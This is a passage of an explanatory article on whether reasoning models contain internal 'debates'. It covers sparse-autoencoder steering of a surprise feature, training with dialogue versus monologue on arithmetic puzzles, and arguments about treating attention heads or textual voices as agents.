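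Gemini also divided each text among separate "perspectives" and described their personalities. The researchers checked this on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. With two speakers, Gemini assigned 82 percent of the words to the right person. But every transcript had at least two speakers, so the check doesn't show how often Gemini would find several voices in text by one person who keeps changing their mind.

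#### The steering experiment

To test whether conversational behaviour improves reasoning, Kim and colleagues steered DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in layer 15 that activates on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. They then added this feature to the residual stream at every step while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$.

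Adding the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. Adding it also made all four conversational behaviours more common and led the model to check results against the target almost six more times per puzzle. Other conversational features, chosen at random, also helped, but they raised accuracy by only 4 percentage points more than random non-conversational features did.

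The feature affects performance, but trying many combinations and noticing which ones fail helps solve the puzzles, so a feature that makes a model stop and reconsider would help even if the text had a single voice. Kim and colleagues also found that steering activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. Those features respond to the text, so more varied text would activate more of them whether or not the model contained debating agents.

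#### Training with and without dialogue

In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent. Questions and conflicts between perspectives became more common, although the training did not reward them directly. Reconciliation barely increased, and the researchers suggest that the approaches competed instead of combining.

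They also fine-tuned models on dialogues or monologues about the same problems before this training. After 150 steps, Llama-3.2-3B reached 40 percent accuracy with dialogues and about 18 percent with monologues. This is good evidence that the form of the examples affects learning in small models. The dialogues may also have contained more checking and changes of approach, which monologues could also contain.

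### Deliberation in text and computation in heads

Writing before answering can help a model resolve a conflict that it handles badly in a single forward pass, because heads in every layer can attend to the tokens it has written. If a model working on the puzzle writes "$30 + 25 - 3 \times 4 = 43$", it can compare 43 with the target of 32 in later passes. A model that writes 100 tokens before answering has 100 more passes in which to compare results, discard a candidate or try a different method.

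When sources contradict each other, the model can write a reason for preferring one answer, such as that the question is about real life. A head then only has to select that answer from the written text, which is much easier than detecting the disagreement and applying a rule within one pass. This doesn't always work. The models that Jiao and colleagues tested often followed a wrong example even when prompted to think step by step.

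A debate in a model's output doesn't show that its attention heads are debating, because the same heads and weights produce every voice. A model can write a play with ten characters without assigning a group of heads to each one. The steering experiment doesn't link voices to heads either, since it changed the residual stream rather than any particular head.

Heads can also have opposing effects on the model's output when the text contains no debate, as happens in GPT-2 when it completes the sentence about John and Mary with a single word.

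Kim and colleagues define a society of thought as text generation that simulates a social exchange. They take no position on whether it is a discourse among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discourse. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go much further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an opinion piece that shares two authors with Kim and colleagues' study. They describe a society of thought "debating inside every reasoning model". Kim and colleagues compared two large reasoning models with ordinary ones, and their interventions used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on one kind of puzzle.

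### "Agent" as a level of description

One reply is that these objections define "agent" too strictly. We say that a company wants to enter a market without attributing that desire to any particular employee, and the description helps us predict what the company will do. Evans and colleagues point out that a courtroom works because "judge" and "attorney" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Similarly, a critic in a model's reasoning could be a real pattern in the text even if no particular attention heads produce it.

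This is a reasonable defence of talking about perspectives in text. It works less well for heads, because simpler descriptions already predict what they do. For example, the counterweights in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments changed roughly linearly with the strength of an earlier signal, and calling them rivals of the earlier heads would not make them easier to predict.

Describing a model as containing debating agents is useful only if it predicts something that a simpler description doesn't. If heads are the right units to treat as players, a game between heads should predict the effects of new interventions better than a game between random groups of the same parameters. Treating a head as having a goal would be justified if the head kept producing the same result by different means when researchers blocked its usual route, including on kinds of prompts they hadn't used to identify the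 goal.

To test claims about voices in text, researchers could identify a critic in the first half of a chain of reasoning, insert an error into the second half, and check whether the critic's earlier behaviour predicts the model's response to the error better than the text's overall rate of checking does. They could also delete the critic's sentences and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting equally long passages that contain as many checks. To connect the voices to attention heads, they would have to find heads whose removal stops the critic from appearing but leaves the other voices and the model's general ability intact, and then show that the same heads produce the critic on unrelated problems.
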